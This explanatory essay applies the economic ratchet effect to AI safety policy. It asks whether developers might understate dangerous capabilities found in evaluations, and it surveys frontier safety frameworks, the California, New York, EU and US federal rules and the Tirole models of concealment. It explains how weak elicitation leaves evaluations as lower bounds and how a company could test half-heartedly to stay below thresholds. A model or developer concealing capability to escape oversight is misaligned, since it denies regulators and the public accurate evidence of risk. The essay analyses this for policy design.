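# Would AI developers under-report dangerous capabilities when disclosure brings stricter rules? The ratchet effect applied to safety thresholds

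## How test results for AI models lead to stricter safety requirements

The ratchet effect occurs when people hold back their performance because whoever sets the terms will respond to good performance by demanding more later. The usual example is a factory worker who earns a fixed sum for each piece. If she makes 120 pieces a day, her manager may decide that the job is easier than it looked and cut the rate, so she makes 90 and does not mention that she could make more. A company that develops AI models may be in a similar position. Before it releases a new model, it tests whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. A high result can bring costly safeguards, a later launch and closer attention from governments, for this model and perhaps later ones. Whether this gives the company a reason to understate what the model can do depends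 largely on what a high result triggers and who sees it.

### What a test can show

Developers call a test of this kind a dangerous-capability evaluation. Some evaluations are written tests in virology or chemistry, and testers compare the model's answers with those of human experts. In others, the model tries to break into a practice computer network. Uplift trials, which are slower and more expensive, compare how far two groups of novices get on a problem, one with the model's help and one without. Companies usually combine several kinds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic ran uplift trials, tested how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate, and scored it on public biology questions.

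The score depends on both the model and how hard the testers try to get its best performance. This effort, called elicitation, includes the prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training that testers use. A model that makes mistakes in long calculations may do well once it can run code. Developers also train their released models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who uses the release version may record mostly refusals and learn little about what the model knows. Testers therefore need a version without that training.

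The effect of repeated attempts is the easiest to quantify. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it solves the task at least once in n tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.05, that is 5% with one try, about 64% with twenty and over 99% with a hundred. Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker can tell that an attempt worked. Someone trying to break into a server can see this at once and keep trying, whereas someone growing a virus may not be able to tell a good protocol from a bad one.

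A test therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. If the model breaks into the practice network, it has shown that it can, even if later attempts fail. If it doesn't break in, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have missed the prompt or tool that would have brought the ability out, and they can't tell which from the failure alone. Even the lower bound holds only for the task tested, since the answers may have been in the model's training data, and a practice network with nobody defending it is easier to enter than a bank's. The piece-rate worker knows roughly how many pieces she could make, whereas the developer has to test its model to find out how capable it is, and it decides how long to keep testing.

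### From a score to a published document

If a new OpenAI model does well on a set of virology problems, the staff who ran the test are the first to find out and know the most about the result. They have the transcripts and the failed attempts, they know which settings they had no time to try, and they often have an opinion on how much higher the score could have been. Outside testers, if the company invites any, get limited time with the model and only the access the company grants.

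Someone then has to decide whether the score means the model has reached a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous capability at which stricter safeguards or other duties apply. Companies mostly define these thresholds in words. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. A percentage score on a virology test doesn't directly show whether a model meets that description. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Both groups work largely from the testers' summary. They also know the planned launch date and have some idea of what the safeguards would cost.

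If the developer judges that the model has crossed the threshold, it adds safeguards. These typically include filters that block dangerous questions, limits on who may use the model, and stronger protection for its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Customers notice some of these safeguards, for instance when a filter blocks a harmless biology question, but they cannot see the evidence behind the developer's decision.

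Developers publish the results last, usually in a system card, a document released with the new model. It gives the company's conclusion, some of the scores and a description of the tests, but seldom includes transcripts or a list of what the testers didn't try. Readers can check whether the conclusion fits the published scores, but they have little way to tell whether the model could have scored higher.

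### What the companies have promised

Companies first tied safeguards to capability thresholds voluntarily, in published policies called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework states which capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more later joined them. By December 2025, twelve had published theirs.

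METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. Nine contain conditions for halting a release, eight contain conditions for halting development itself, and all twelve provide for some kind of safeguard on released models. Only seven state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities during testing. That last count may matter most for under-reporting, because a threshold has little effect if the company can test for it half-heartedly.

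METR quotes the thresholds of the three developers whose policies people discuss most. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold called CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which a model reached if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, concerned help to state weapons programmes. In 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with one in which it promises to do less on its own if its rivals do not do the same. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sorts its "Critical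 Capability Levels" into misuse, AI research and misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model reaches the first level for weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm "at severe scale".

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave room for judgement, and the company that makes the judgement will also pay for the safeguards. Numerical thresholds would leave less room. METR reports that xAI and the coding company Magic, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on benchmark scores, but a fixed score may become less informative as models and tests change. Under such a framework, a reported capability determines nearly everything the company must do, but all twelve policies also allow for revision, so the company can change what a given result requires.

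### What the law looks at

Laws, by contrast, generally apply to a developer because of its size or because of the computing power used to develop a model, and test results matter only after that. The table lists the main rules according to what makes them apply.

| Rule | What brings a developer or model under it | What a higher reported capability changes |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company's own decision to adopt one | Safeguards, security and whether release may go ahead |
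| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | No new duty in the statute, but the developer must do what its own framework then requires |
| New York's RAISE Act | Computing power and revenue, on California's pattern | As in California |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, by presumption | The model moves into a higher risk tier, with the measures attached to it |
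| US federal review | Capability on a classified cyber benchmark | The model comes under the review |
| White House accord of September 2026 | A company's signature | Nothing specific |

California's law is the most developed American example. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later rounds of training. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, crime by an unsupervised model, or loss of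 control.

Large developers must publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer defines its thresholds and what it does when a model reaches them, but the law lets the developer choose the thresholds. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets or security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

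Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are due every three months, though developers may set a different schedule if it is reasonable and they notify the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the press does not see them, and they cover only the assessments the company chose to make. Developers must also report a critical safety incident, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone, within 15 days of discovering it.

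The law also bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and bars large developers from misleading anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so a careless claim is not exempt even if the developer believes it. But a company that runs a reasonable set of tests, honestly concludes that its model is below the threshold and turns out to be wrong has probably not broken the law.

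The maximum fine for large developers is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the bottom of the "large" category, and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories. Violations include a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. The Attorney General can therefore enforce safeguards that a developer once promised voluntarily, but only if the developer concludes that its model has crossed the threshold that triggers them.

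A company may worry more about whistleblower protections than about the fine. These protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, including many of the people who see raw test results. If they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, their employer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the company's response.

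California may have tied entry to computing power because it is fairly easy for developers to predict and for outsiders to verify. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, considering, among other factors, whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify it. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, but nobody knows a model's capabilities until it exists. A developer also cannot lower its operation count by testing badly, although it could train a smaller model. The drawback is that operations are a rough guide to danger, since two models trained with the same computing power can differ a lot in what they can do.

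New York nearly adopted a stricter rule, then moved towards California's SB 53. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that December that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed replacing the bill's text with language copied verbatim from SB 53. She signed the act later that month after agreeing amendments with the legislature. The amended act, in force from January 2027, keeps some provisions that differ from SB 53's, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with a law that Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) described as the strongest in the country so far.

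In the European Union, the computing power used to train a model largely determines whether it faces stricter rules, and its capabilities then affect what the developer must do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Evidence about capability can also matter at this stage, because the developer may argue that its model is an exception and the Commission may add models that fall below the threshold. Most leading developers meet the resulting duties by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that the Commission accepts as a way of complying. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, which METR reproduces, signatories must divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers defined by model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A developer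 whose model reaches the top tier must therefore add another above it. Of all the published rules, this one comes closest to a built-in ratchet, although the developer drafts the new tier itself. Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a fuller report on each model than the one they publish.

### Federal checks before release

The American federal position is harder to state because official practice and the published texts differ. In early December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) examined three bills before Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet*. One would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, and they wrote that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

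The administration's own order is weaker. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and one clause rules out using the section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so as the order is worded, an alarming result in biology would not make a model "covered". Still, this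 is the only rule in the table where a model's measured capability determines whether the rule applies and an outside party sets the threshold.

Events in the same month went well beyond the order. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would limit GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, and added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The claim by Hashim and colleagues therefore accurately describes what happened in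 June, even though no statute or order requires approval. A company that declined the voluntary review would have known about the government's recent directive to Anthropic.

As late as March 2026, federal policy centred on removing obstacles to AI innovation, including burdensome regulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Anthropic then warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit, and officials' concern grew. Some of the president's allies blamed the company for the scrutiny that followed. O'Brien quotes David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, as saying that Anthropic's chief executive came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Another developer could well conclude that being frank about a dangerous capability invites scrutiny.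 The episode is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the capability was real and officials would probably have learned of it anyway once customers had the model, so the warning may have changed the timing more than the outcome.

In August the White House and the leading developers settled on a framework for these reviews at a meeting described in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The administration did not publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, notes that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers or who has access to the text. Because of this secrecy, nobody outside the arrangement could tell if the government lowered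 the threshold after an impressive test result.

A centre within the Commerce Department, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does much of the federal testing. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, date from 5 May 2026 and add to earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated. Under the new agreements, developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This makes the tests more informative, because refusals no longer hide the model's knowledge. The centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access before and after release but did not provide for public transparency, as the Congressional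 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some of its staff report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), so a developer that gives the centre a candid view of its model can no longer assume that the findings will stay with technical staff.

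The newest layer has no capability trigger. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed an accord with the president. They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The White House announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Deadlines came in December. Each company must hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord also states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to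 'self-police' AI development*). The six companies have therefore agreed to be audited before they know what rules the government may later base on the findings.

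## The ratchet effect in the models of Tirole and his co-authors

Economists have built formal models of the ratchet effect since about 1980. Jean Tirole, who won the 2014 Nobel prize in economics, developed the standard ones with several co-authors. They worked out when a firm will hold back and how much the planner or regulator that sets its terms would have to pay to prevent it.

### Piece rates and plan targets

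Factory workers understood the ratchet effect long before economists modelled it. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) quote the psychologists Katz and Kahn on a belief among workers, "not without some factual basis", that management will not keep paying a high rate to people who make far more than the standard amount. A colleague also told Laffont and Tirole about garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

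The ratchet effect also occurred in whole enterprises in planned economies such as the Soviet Union. A central planner gave each factory an output target and paid a bonus for exceeding it, then used this year's output to set next year's target. A manager who beat the target by a wide margin faced a harder one the following year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this way of setting targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning" and worked out how a manager should respond to it.

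The effect can be strong under a simple rule of this kind. Suppose that a factory earns $2 for each unit above its target, and that the planner raises next year's target by half of any excess. One more unit this year earns $2, but it makes the target half a unit higher next year, a quarter of a unit higher the year after, and so on. If output in later years stays the same, and the manager values each year's money at 90% of the previous year's, the extra unit is worth only about 36 cents to him. In general, if the bonus per unit is b, the planner adds a share h of the excess to the target, and the manager values each year's money at δ times the previous year's, the extra unit is worth b(1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − h)). A manager who cares a lot about the future (δ close to 1) gains almost nothing from producing more.

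Weitzman took the rule for revising targets as given. His manager knows in advance how far the target will move, and the planner follows the formula whatever it learns about the factory. That makes the problem easier to solve, but a real planner that sees high output will conclude that the factory is more productive than expected and choose new terms to suit. Tirole and his co-authors built their models around this inference, which Weitzman's model leaves out.

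### A two-day example

The logic is easiest to follow with piece rates. Gibbons (1987), in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes*, used the newer theory to explain why so many attempts to introduce piece rates failed at the turn of the twentieth century. In his model, the worker has information the firm lacks, and the firm cannot see how hard she works. He proved that if neither side can make binding commitments about the future, no pay scheme, piece-rate or otherwise, will stop the worker from restricting output.

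Suppose a fast worker can make 15 pieces a day and a slow one 10. The job lasts two days, and the employer pays $2 a piece and can tell the two kinds of worker apart only by their output. The fast worker values both days equally and would give up $6 in pay to make only 10 pieces in a day. If she makes 15 on the first day, the employer cuts her rate for the second day to about $1.33, so that a full day's work pays $20, the same as a slow worker earns.

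| What the fast worker does | Day one | Day two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 15 pieces at once, after which the employer cuts the rate | $30 | $20 | $50 |
| Makes 10 pieces on day one and 15 on day two | $20 in pay and $6 in ease | $30 | $56 |
| Makes 15 pieces each day at a rate the employer cannot change | $30 | $30 | $60 |

Hiding her speed costs her $4 on the first day, because she loses $10 in pay and gains $6 worth of ease. It saves her $10 on the second day. There is no third day, so on the second day she has no reason to hide and makes 15 pieces at the full rate. She would still hide on the first day if she cared less about the second, as long as she gave it at least 40% as much weight.

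The employer gains nothing from being free to cut the rate. Over the two days it pays $50 whether she reveals her speed or hides it, and it gets 30 pieces if she reveals it and 25 if she hides it. With a fixed rate it would pay $60 for 30 pieces. That is $10 more than it pays when she hides her speed, for five more pieces, or $2 each, which it was willing to pay from the start.

### Paying a firm to reveal its capacity

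The employer could also get the fast worker to show her speed by paying more per piece on the first day. Easing off would then cost her the pay for five pieces at the higher rate, less the $6. This loss must be at least the $10 that hiding her speed saves her on the second day, so the first-day rate must be at least $3.20. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, showed that a planner who cannot bind itself may do best with this kind of overpayment. The work first appeared as a technical report under the same title (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983).

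In their model, a planner buys output from a firm in two periods. The firm's productivity is either high or low, stays the same in both periods, and is known only to the firm. They describe productivity as the ability of the workers and managers, or the "true capacity of the firm". The planner pays a lump sum, which may be negative, plus a bonus for each unit. It sees the firm's output but not its costs, so when output is modest it cannot tell whether the firm has low productivity and is working hard or has high productivity and is making little effort. After the first period, the planner revises its estimate of the firm's productivity using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. It then offers the terms that look best given the new estimate.

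The firm's behavior in the first period depends on what it expects in the second. If the planner has learned that the firm's productivity is high, it sets terms that the firm is only just willing to accept and that leave it no surplus. If the planner is still unsure, it has to offer terms that a low-productivity firm would accept. A high-productivity firm can take the same terms, produce more cheaply and keep the difference. The planner could shrink this surplus by lowering the bonus, but a low-productivity firm would then produce less. The more likely the planner thinks it is that the firm has low productivity, the less willing it is to give up that output, and the more generous its terms become. A high-productivity firm therefore earns most in the second period if the planner is certain that the firm's productivity is low.

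A low-productivity firm has nothing to gain from pretending. The planner leaves it without a surplus in the second period whatever it believes, so the firm produces whatever pays best in the first. A high-productivity firm can do the same, or it can copy the low-productivity firm's output, which costs it some profit now and earns it a surplus later. Freixas and his co-authors call the profit it gives up the cost of concealing its productivity, and the result depends on how this cost compares with the later gain:

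- If the cost is low, a high-productivity firm always copies. Both kinds of firm then produce the same amount and the planner learns nothing. Economists call this pooling.
- If the cost is high, the firm produces openly, and its output tells the planner what kind of firm it is. This is separating.
- In between, a high-productivity firm hides some of the time. If such firms always hid, the planner would still suspect a firm with low output and would offer it less, so hiding would not be worth the cost. If they never hid, low output would convince the planner completely, and hiding would pay very well.

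The planner can make each unit that the firm holds back more expensive by raising the first-period bonus, at least when the firm's costs follow a fairly regular pattern. Freixas and colleagues proved that, in that case, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as the one the planner would choose if there were only one period. The planner does not need to raise the bonus above that level if it already makes firms reveal which kind they are. This can happen when the firm cares little about the future and the two kinds of firm are very different, but never when the firm values both periods equally.

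How much extra the planner has to pay to tell the two firms apart depends on how different they are. In an example from Freixas and colleagues, the cost of production rises with the square of output, and the more productive firm would produce a fixed percentage more than the other at any given bonus. If this difference is 50% and the firm values both periods equally, the first-period bonus has to be about 1.7 times the full-information level, which is what the planner would pay if it knew everything. If the difference is only 10%, the bonus has to be about 3.3 times that level. (The general multiple is the square root of δH/(H − L), where H and L are the high and low productivities.) The planner also gains less from telling similar firms apart, so it does better to accept pooling in that case. Even then, the bonus is above the full-information level, because some of the firms producing the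 low output are more productive ones that could make more at little cost.

The planner can instead set harsher first-period terms, under which a low-productivity firm refuses to produce. Any firm that does produce then reveals that its productivity is high. The terms must still be attractive enough that a high-productivity firm doesn't sit out the period to pass as a low-productivity one. Freixas and colleagues show that this can be the planner's best strategy even when it would want both kinds of firm to produce if there were only one period. In that case, the low-productivity firm doesn't produce in the first period only because the high-productivity firm could have imitated its output.

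### Why a small understatement pays

In a model with only two levels of efficiency, a firm that wants to understate what it can do has to pretend to be much less efficient than it is. Laffont and Tirole allowed efficiency to vary continuously, so that a firm could also pretend to be very slightly less efficient, and this made concealment much harder to prevent.

In each of two periods, their firm carries out a project for a regulator at a cost of

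c = β − e

where β is what the project would cost if the managers made no effort to save money, and e is the amount their effort saves. An efficient firm has a low β. The managers know β, which is the same in both periods, and they choose e. The regulator sees only c. If the project costs 80, the firm may have started from 100 and saved 20, or started from 90 and saved 10. The regulator covers the cost and adds a payment, and the managers gain the payment minus the burden of their effort, which grows faster the more they save. Events then run as follows:

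1. The regulator, which knows only how likely each value of β is, announces what it will pay for each level of cost in the first period.
2. The firm accepts or quits. If it accepts, it chooses its effort, and the regulator sees the cost and pays.
3. The regulator works out what the cost implies about β and announces the payments for the second period.
4. The firm again accepts or quits, and chooses its effort.

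If there were only one period, the regulator could normally set payments so that every type of firm chose a different cost, which would reveal the firm's type. Laffont and Tirole proved that no schedule of first-period payments can make every type choose a different cost when there is a second period in which the regulator can use what it learns from the first.

The proof starts with a firm that has revealed its β. The regulator then demands the efficient amount of effort, e*, and pays just enough to make up for it, so the firm gains nothing. Suppose a firm with β = 90 instead chooses the first-period cost that the regulator expects from a firm with β = 91. In the second period, the regulator asks for a cost of 91 − e* and pays for effort e*. The firm can reach that cost with effort e* − 1, and it keeps the payment for the effort it didn't make. At the efficient level, avoiding a unit of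 effort is worth about as much to the managers as the unit of cost that effort would save, so the firm gains about 1. A firm that understates its efficiency by a small amount x gains about x, or δx if it gives the second period a weight of δ. This gain is "first-order", meaning that it shrinks in proportion to x.

As the understatement gets smaller, the loss in the first period shrinks much faster than the gain. If the firm had been choosing the cost that earned it most in that period, its profit was at a peak, and profit changes very little close to a peak. Moving away by x loses an amount roughly proportional to x², which is called a "second-order" loss. If the loss is x² and the gain is 0.9x, a firm that understates by 0.1 loses 0.01 and gains 0.09, which is 9 times the loss. A firm that understates by 0.01 loses 0.0001 and gains 0.009, which is 90 times the loss. Even a firm that cared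 very little about the second period would therefore profit from a small enough understatement.

The regulator could try to change this by making the first-period payment fall steeply as costs rise. To stop firms from understating their efficiency, it would have to ensure that a firm loses at least δx in the first period by looking x less efficient than it is. But a firm could then earn about δx extra by looking x more efficient than it is. It would lose nothing later, because an honest firm earns nothing in the second period anyway, and a firm that has exaggerated can quit if the new terms are too demanding. Any schedule steep enough to prevent understatement therefore encourages exaggeration.

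This is consistent with the finding that two types of firm can separate. With only a few types, a firm cannot understate by a tiny amount, and a large understatement may cost it too much. Laffont and Tirole also examined many separate types and found that, as the types get closer together, the regulator can separate them all only with increasingly extreme cost levels, which cannot be worth it.

Firms may still reveal some information by sorting themselves into bands of similar efficiency. Every firm in a band chooses the same cost, so the regulator learns which band a firm belongs to and little else. If the burden of effort rises with its square, the costs that neighbouring bands choose must be at least δe* apart, where e* is the amount efficient effort would save. For example, if e* is 20 and δ is 0.9, the gap is at least 18.

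Laffont and Tirole found that a regulator who is already fairly sure how efficient the firm is should accept what they call "much pooling". The best simple arrangement is close to a single cost target for everyone. They could not rule out more complicated arrangements in which firms switch back and forth between cost levels, but even then some firms of very different efficiency choose the same cost. In the one-period version, by contrast, the regulator would want firms of each efficiency level to choose a different cost, however small the regulator's uncertainty.

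A common target does not necessarily reduce firms' average effort. The most efficient firms can meet it with little effort. The regulator expects this and sets the target high, so the least efficient firms work harder than they would if the regulator knew everything about them. Laffont and Tirole fully work out the case where the burden of effort rises with the square of effort and all types are equally likely. In that case, average effort in the first period is the same as it would be without a ratchet effect. Someone who looked only at average performance could therefore miss the effect. Clearer signs would be that firms of different ability produce suspiciously similar results, and that the able ones improve once good results can no longer bring them tougher targets.

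### What a binding promise changes

All of this follows from the regulator's freedom to use what it learns. Laffont and Tirole also considered a regulator that could fix the terms for both periods at the start. Such a regulator does best by offering the optimal one-period scheme in both periods, a result they credit to earlier work by Baron and Besanko and by Roberts. Firms reveal their efficiency in the first period, and the regulator does not use the information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper for his Nobel prize, calls this the "perfect commitment outcome".

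A regulator can do better by promising to ignore useful information because the firm anticipates the second period. Whatever the regulator plans to take from a firm that reveals itself, it must either pay the firm that much beforehand or accept concealment. In the two-day example, an employer that remains free to change the rate gets the fast worker to reveal their speed by offering $3.20 a piece on the first day. It pays that worker $48 on the first day and $20 on the second, or $68 for 30 pieces. An employer that can commit to a fixed rate pays $60 for the same 30 pieces. The first employer also has to pay slow workers $3.20 a piece on the first day, although they had nothing to reveal.

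Freixas and colleagues give a more general argument. A planner that can commit could always promise to do what it would have done without commitment, so the power to commit never leaves it worse off and usually leaves it better off. This is true from the planner's position at the start. By the second period it knows which firms are efficient and would like to remove the surplus it promised to let them keep, even though it was right to make that promise.

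A formal contract does not fully solve this. In a later model, which the Academy describes, Laffont and Tirole looked at a regulator that cannot break a two-period contract alone but can change it if the firm agrees. The best one-period scheme asks less efficient firms for too little effort, because this makes it less profitable for efficient firms to imitate them. Once the firms have revealed how efficient they are, the low effort is no longer needed for this purpose, and the regulator and a less efficient firm would both gain by agreeing on more effort and sharing the savings. But an efficient firm that expects such a deal has more reason to pose as a less efficient one. To avoid this, the regulator would have to be able to refuse changes that both sides wanted.

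Laffont and Tirole, like Freixas and colleagues, doubted that governments can commit this firmly. An administration cannot bind its successor, and Freixas and colleagues add that a new planner may not feel obliged to honour the last one's schemes. Writing terms years ahead for every firm and every contingency is also expensive, and a planner may have good reasons to change them when it learns something new about costs or the product's value. Laffont and Tirole note that a government that expects to lose office will probably care less about the future than the firm does. This makes pooling even more likely, because the government has less interest in paying now for information that its successor will use.

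Weaker promises can help, though. Laffont and Tirole mention a model by Baron and Besanko in which the regulator may revise its terms but must treat the firm "fairly", and the firm in return commits to staying. Firms in that model can fully reveal their efficiency in the first period. The firm's promise also matters, because it stops the firm from exaggerating its efficiency, taking the higher payment and then leaving.

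### When the result holds

Freixas and colleagues expected the ratchet effect to turn up well outside planned economies. A typist who works fast is soon given more typing, and a regulator lowers a firm's price after the firm cuts its costs. They also cite Yao's work on car emissions, where the government tightens its standards over time and manufacturers have to consider how the engines they build today will affect the next standard. All these cases involve lasting private information, repeated dealings, no commitment to future terms, and terms that get worse after good performance. If one of these conditions is missing, the reason to hold back weakens or disappears.

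The ratchet effect requires a firm's hidden efficiency to persist, because otherwise this year's performance would not help the regulator predict next year's. Efficiency does not have to stay exactly the same, however. Laffont and Tirole show that when it is very likely to stay close to its earlier level, a single target for all firms still beats any scheme that separates all the types.

The ratchet effect also requires that the regulator can't observe the firm's capacity. The Academy distinguishes the ratchet effect from a related problem, in which a regulator lowers a firm's payments after the firm has invested in cheaper technology. That can happen even if the regulator knows everything about the firm. The firm then has nothing to hide, so it responds by investing less. A regulator that could measure efficiency directly would end the ratchet effect but not this second problem.

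Repeated dealings matter because a firm holds back only to protect later earnings, which is why the fast worker makes 15 pieces on her last day. The ratchet effect also requires that she depend on this particular employer. If other employers would pay her full value once they had seen what she could do, a rate cut would drive her away. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which this kind of competition nearly eliminated the effect.

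Finally, the ratchet effect requires that good performance make the later terms worse. It does in these models because every dollar the firm keeps is a cost to the public, so the regulator takes back as much as it can once the firm's performance has shown how much that is. By contrast, an employer that promoted its fastest workers would give them a reason to show their speed. Laffont and Tirole point to a model by Bengt Holmström in which employers compete for managers whose ability nobody yet knows, and the managers try to prove that they are good.

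## Evidence that workers and regulated firms hide what they can do

Researchers, like employers, cannot see how much workers could have produced, so it is hard to tell whether they are holding back. Old interviews suggest that some do. Charness and colleagues quote one that the sociologist Stanley Mathewson published in 1931, in which an employee of a large American tyre plant described how piece workers in one department raised their earnings to $12 a day and the company cut the rate. The workers concluded that $7 was the most it would pay, and took care not to earn more. Economists have measured such restraint either by giving people a known capacity in a laboratory game or by comparing people who had a reason to hide their capacity with similar people who did not.

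### A laboratory game with and without competition

Charness and colleagues ran a game with 159 people recruited from engineering and business schools in France. Some participants played owners of food stands on a campus, others played able workers who rented a stand and kept the takings, and a computer played the less able workers. In the first week the rent was 15. The owner then saw whether the worker's output had been high or low and set the rent for the next two weeks at either 30 or 66. A less able worker would lose money at 66 and refuse, but an able worker would still accept, so an owner who knew the worker was able would charge 66.

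An able worker who produced at full capacity in the first week earned 35, then 34 at the higher rent, for a total of 69. One who held back earned 22.5, then 70 at the lower rent, for a total of 92.5. Able workers held back about 4% of the time when the game stopped after the first week and 61% of the time when it continued. Nine of the 14 able workers seldom revealed their ability, while four always did, apparently without realizing that this would reduce their total earnings.

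In two other versions of the game, either two owners competed for each worker or two workers competed for each stand.

| | No competition | Two owners per worker | Two workers per owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able workers hid their ability | 61% | 0% | 12% |
| Owners charged the high rent after high output | 92% | 30% | 94% |
| Owners charged the high rent after low output | 12% | 5% | 46% |
| Able workers' average earnings | 80 | 104 | 44 |

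With two owners per worker, an owner who raised the rent usually lost the worker to the other owner, so able workers could show what they could do and still get a low rent. With two workers per owner, owners often replaced a worker who had produced little, and often charged the high rent anyway, so hiding achieved much less. At the frequencies in the experiment, an able worker with a stand could expect to make about 61 in total by hiding and about 69 by not hiding, compared with about 88 and 72 without competition. Able workers were mostly candid in both competitive versions, but they earned more than twice as much when owners competed for workers.

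Competition for workers may help only if the hidden information is about the worker. Kanemoto and MacLeod (1990), in *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Second-Hand Workers*, showed that competition makes efficient piece rates possible when workers are hiding their own ability. If they are hiding how easy the job is, Gibbons's result still applies and piece rates remain inefficient. This is because other employers value a worker's speed but have no use for her knowledge that one machine at her old factory is easy to run.

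### Real work

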